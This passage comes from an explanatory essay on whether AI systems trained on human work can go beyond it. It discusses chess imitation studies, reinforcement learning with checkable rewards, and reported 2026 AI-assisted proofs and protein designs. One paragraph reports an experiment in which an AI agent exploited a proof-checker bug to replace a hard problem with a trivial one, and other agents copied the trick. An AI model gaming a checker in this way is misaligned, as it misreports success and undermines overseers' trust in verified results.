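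One season covers only a limited number of storms, and the model's lead may shrink as the specialists learn when to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor also made their prediction about two other tasks, not weather. But they chose trained people working with automated tools as their standard, and a machine working alone beat that standard on storm tracks, well inside the two-week limit.

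## Mathematics and science: can systems trained on human work go beyond it?

AlphaZero learned chess from the game itself, whereas language models begin by learning to predict text that people wrote. A perfect imitator of human writing would repeat human mistakes and stop where human knowledge stops, so AlphaZero's success doesn't guarantee that language models can surpass the people they learn from. If they can't, the limit is only a method ceiling, but it matters a great deal because most of today's leading AI systems start from a language model.

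### The abstraction barrier

Genewein and colleagues call one form of this objection the abstraction barrier and credit it to their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Current models are very good at absorbing and recombining concepts that people have already put into words and symbols. But Lerchner argues that computation alone cannot produce basic new concepts, such as force or causality. In his view, only an agent with experience of the world can connect symbols to real things.

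Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as usual, but with no science from Isaac Newton onwards. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism to build on.

No person alive in 1650 could have reached general relativity either. Physicists took another two and a half centuries to get there, and they relied on measurements that nobody in 1650 had the instruments to make. A fairer test would be whether the model could arrive at universal gravitation, as Newton did from the science that came before him. Nobody can run this test properly, because too little writing from before Newton survives to train a modern model.

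Even if the barrier is real, Genewein and colleagues think large groups of AI systems might go far beyond people through speed, memory and sheer numbers rather than deeper concepts.

### Imitators that beat their teachers

A model that imitates many people can do better than any of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models on chess games from Lichess. They capped the players' ratings at 1,000 for one model, 1,300 for another and 1,500 for a third. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

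Such a model gives each possible move a probability and then picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If the model gives move $i$ the probability $p_i$, then at temperature $\tau$ it plays that move with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose that 40 per cent of weak players find the good move in some position, and the rest split evenly among three different blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model copies them and blunders 60 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, the formula raises every probability to the tenth power. The good move was twice as likely as each blunder, so now it is 1,024 times as likely, and the model plays it 99.7 per cent of the time. This works like a vote among the weak players, which the good move wins because their mistakes are split among three blunders.

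With the temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500. A player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93 per cent against them, so the first model was far better than the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the gain came from a few positions in which one bad move could decide the game.

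The third model did not improve on its teachers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a player rated 1,000 plays much like one rated 1,500 who makes random slips, but that random slips are not the only difference between players rated 1,500 and 2,000. The stronger players' moves were also less varied. Voting cannot remove a mistake that most of the voters share, and the same limit applies to crowds who estimate a number. Zhang and colleagues describe their result as "just denoising of errors" and say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

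A model can surpass the experts it imitates in other ways. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a set of facts and simulated experts who each knew some of them. When 100 experts were each right about only 20 per cent of the facts and made random errors about the rest, a model trained on their writing got over 80 per cent right, in effect by taking a vote among them. But a model could also score almost perfectly by learning from specialists who each knew just 1 per cent of the facts, provided there were enough of them and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

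Some questions required combining two facts known to different experts, such as the birthplace of a town's mayor when one expert knows the mayors and another knows the birthplaces. The model answered 34 per cent of these correctly, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing rule, and over 60 per cent when it could write down the intermediate step. It reached conclusions that no single expert could have reached, though only from facts the experts had supplied. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills.

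Imitation can also hide what a model can do. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied Maia-2, a program that predicts which move a player of a given rating would make. They chose positions where it blundered when imitating a weak player but found the best move when imitating a strong one. Its internal activations contained almost the same information about 172 chess concepts at every rating. When the researchers retrained only the final layer, it found the best move 83 per cent of the time at the lowest ratings, up from 14 per cent. Maia-2 had learned from strong players as well as weak ones, so this does not show that it had surpassed them. It does suggest that we should not judge what a language model could do by the average quality of the text it imitates.

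### Rewards for answers that a computer can check

For the leading models, imitation is only the first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes many solutions to the same problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The problem might be to write software that passes a set of tests, or to prove a theorem in a form that a computer can check. Because no person needs to have written the correct solution first, this training can in principle reward results that no person has produced.

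Researchers disagree about whether it teaches new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. They compare how often a model solves a problem in one attempt with how often it succeeds at least once in many. If each attempt has probability $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training might raise its success rate in a single attempt to 60 per cent without making it able to solve anything new. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes whether training adds new abilities as a question that is still open, and cites a 2025 study in which the original models caught up with the trained versions when both had enough attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines cases in which the trained model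 even solved fewer different problems over many attempts than the original did.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that the training does create new abilities, by making a model reliable enough at small steps to combine them into long solutions. A model that gets each step of a 50-step problem right 70 per cent of the time will solve the whole problem about once in 55 million attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95 per cent, it will solve the problem about 8 per cent of the time. The original model could have solved it in theory, but nobody would ever have seen it do so. For long problems, it therefore matters little in practice whether training creates a new ability or makes an old one more reliable.

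Problems the model never solves are a more serious obstacle, because they give it no rewards to learn from. AlphaZero avoided this in self-play because its opponent was always about as strong as it was. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a similar remedy for language models, training them in stages from easier problems to harder ones.

The method also depends on the checker, since training rewards whatever it accepts. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick soon spread to many of the others. Some agents denounced the cheating and organised a boycott.

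### Short answers to old questions

Open problems provide the best evidence of whether AI can go beyond human work, because they have no existing solutions to imitate. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, AI helped solve hundreds of long-standing problems between September and late November 2026.

One problem solved soon afterwards concerns linear operators, which are rules that move the points of a space while keeping straight lines straight. Turning a globe is an example. Most points move to new places, but every point on the axis stays on the axis, so mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace. They wanted to know whether every operator must have one when the space has infinitely many dimensions but still has lengths and angles as ordinary space does. (They exclude operators that stretch things without limit, and they do not count the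 central point alone or the whole space.)

Mathematicians had worked on the invariant subspace problem since at least the 1950s. In December 2026 Anthropic published a negative answer. An internal version of its model Claude had constructed an operator with no invariant subspace. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines the construction. It starts with finite-dimensional spaces and operators that send every point to zero when applied enough times. It then joins these into larger and larger systems, with small adjustments at each stage, and takes the limit.

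People contributed little to this proof apart from the question. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. The auditors ran a formal version through three independent proof checkers, and it passed all three.

The proof seems to recombine known ideas. Its ingredients are standard, and mathematicians had already found operators like this for spaces without angles. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the website Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that the proof is only five pages long. If experts missed such a short argument for decades, existing concepts probably allowed many more discoveries than people had made.

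The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939 in its general form, gives the same impression. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude in July 2026 to find a counterexample short enough to fit in a post on X. Someone on a mathematics forum had remarked in 2017 that, for all anyone knew, a smart undergraduate could write one down. The original two-dimensional version is still open.

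### Two sums that differ only in their signs

Another of the year's results concerns two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. If the rows of a 2 × 2 grid are $a, b$ and $c, d$, its determinant is $ad - bc$ and its permanent is $ad + bc$. For a 13 × 13 grid, each is a sum of more than six billion products. Students learn a shortcut that gives the determinant in roughly 1,500 steps, but nobody had found a comparable shortcut for the permanent.

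In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that no shortcut exists for calculating the permanent. Specialists write his conjecture as VP ≠ VNP, where VP contains the calculations that have such shortcuts and VNP is a wider class that includes the permanent. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs that he was right. The number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent eventually grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

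NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that an internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof, and that no human mathematician had checked it when the company released it. Anthropic relied instead on Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that OpenAI's proof appeared about six hours later and took a partly different approach.

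There is some evidence that these results needed new ideas. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) says that many of the new results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are grids of numbers with any number of dimensions. It suggests that AI is creating general mathematical tools as well as solving individual problems. However, people have used geometry to attack Valiant's problem since about 2000, so the framework may be less new than it looks.

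One of the papers OpenAI released the following day was about multiplying two square grids of numbers of size $n$. The best method people had found takes about $n^{2.37}$ steps when $n$ is very large. OpenAI proved that about $n^{2.25}$ steps are enough and that no method can do better. This answered a question open since 1969 and showed exactly where the task ceiling is, some distance above the best human result.

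### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a well-known formula estimates about 130 too many. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a million is 1,000. Riemann expressed it in terms of where the zeta function equals zero. Generations of mathematicians tried to prove it, and many regarded it as the most important open problem in their field.

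On 20 November 2026, 167 years after Riemann stated his hypothesis, Alpöge released a proof that he had developed with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the next day. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that two tools also confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Without that check, a computer could accept a valid proof of a different theorem.

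Alpöge contributed much more to this proof than people did to the other two. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says that he worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces a note in which Alpöge explains that he had planned to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right counterpart of that setting. He writes that Claude then went far ahead of him and that he does not yet understand all of its arguments.

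Alpöge describes the proof as derived from Sergei Stepanov's argument for a simpler, related hypothesis. Stepanov's argument counts repeated roots, which have no obvious equivalent among whole numbers. Claude suggested imitating the repetition with a very long chain of theta lifts, a known operation. For a calculation with a million terms, the chain would have 1,000 links.

It is too early to say whether the proof contains new concepts. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge's account fits at least the second of these. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version used many ideas people had already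 toyed with, but at first glance he thought the full proof used completely different ingredients. His colleague James Maynard said that nobody could yet tell how much of the full proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much was existing technique.

Mathematicians care about this because they value concepts more than knowing whether a statement is true. Before anyone had thought of negative numbers, nobody could subtract three from two, however skilled they were at arithmetic. The Lean files would take about 16 years to read at ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, so researchers are trying to condense them into explanations that specialists can follow. If one of those explanations contains a basic idea that nobody had before, it will be strong evidence against the abstraction barrier, at least in mathematics.

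If the explanations contain no such idea, the barrier could still be real, but it would matter less than it seemed, because combining existing concepts would have been enough to solve a problem that people had failed to solve for 167 years. The experiments by Abreu and colleagues make this less surprising, since a model that has learned from every specialist can combine facts that no single specialist knows. People might eventually have solved the problem themselves. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI, though he says it is far from ready. But the proofs of 2026 are hard to reconcile with a ceiling near the human level in mathematics, particularly those in which people played almost no part.

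### Curves of ever higher rank

AI has made a different kind of progress with elliptic curves, which are the solutions of equations of the form

$$y^2 = x^3 + Ax + B$$

Number theorists look for solutions in which $x$ and $y$ are both fractions. A straight line through two of them usually meets the curve at a third, so a few solutions can generate infinitely many others. A curve's rank is, roughly, the number of independent solutions needed to generate the rest. The table gives the highest rank anyone had demonstrated by each date. The dates up to August 2026 come from Spider's Web's *Matematycy bili ten rekord latami. Claude potrzebował kilku dni* (2026).

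| Date | Rank of at least |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 24 |
| 2006 | 28 |
| 2024 | 29 |
| 20 August 2026 | 30 |
| 23 August 2026 | 31 |
| November 2026 | 32 |

Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell found the two August curves with Claude. In their prompt, printed in Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie*, they asked for a curve of rank at least 30 along with 30 independent solutions. A computer can check such an answer easily, so developers can train models for this kind of task.

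Progress was very fast, but *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) treats the search as an example of what AI can't yet do. The AI-assisted searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Nobody has settled whether ranks have an upper limit, and each new record shows only that the limit, if there is one, is higher than people knew. Settling that question requires an argument about all elliptic curves, and finding another high-rank curve may not help mathematicians develop one.

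### When the answer takes months

Lean can check a mathematical proof of 17 million lines within a day, and few other subjects have a comparable way to test work. Understanding AI suggests that the intelligence behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so models might solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky drew a more alarming conclusion from the same proof. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". On both views, extra intelligence helps most where feedback is fast and clear.

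Experiments often give clear feedback, but slowly. Genewein and colleagues argue that an AI could propose new physical laws or biological mechanisms very quickly, but would then have to test them only as fast as physical experiments allow. If AI systems need new concepts to keep improving, and new concepts require experiments, their intelligence may grow only as fast as experimental science does.

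More researchers would not remove this limit. Genewein and colleagues estimate that after little more than a year of growth in computing power, an AI company could run enough artificial researchers to match the 18-fold increase in researchers that chip-making has needed since the 1970s. But they would still have to wait for their results.

How much waiting for experiments slows an AI down depends on whether it only thinks faster than people or also chooses better experiments. If a ten-year project consisted of two years of thinking and eight years of experiments, an AI that thought infinitely fast would finish it in eight years. If it also chose experiments well enough to need only half of them, it would finish in four.

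Protein design is a good test of this because a laboratory can check whether a design works. Many drugs work by binding to a particular protein in the body. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins using reasoning and code, a task usually done by specialised biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five targets. UA.News reported in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026) that about 11 per cent of the designs succeeded.

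A success rate of 11 per cent is useful in a laboratory that can test many designs at once, though it would be terrible for a mathematician's proofs. If each design has an independent 11 per cent chance of binding, then 20 designs have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one that works. At a rate of one in a thousand, the laboratory would have to test about 2,300 designs for the same chance. Better designs can therefore save much experimental work, even though each test takes as long as before.

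These results show that a system trained largely on human writing can produce new things that work in the physical world. They are weaker evidence that it designs proteins better than people do. Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, and human experts use such models too, so a fair comparison would give both sides the same tools. Binding is also an early step towards a medicine, since a protein that binds perfectly may still be toxic or break down too quickly in the body.
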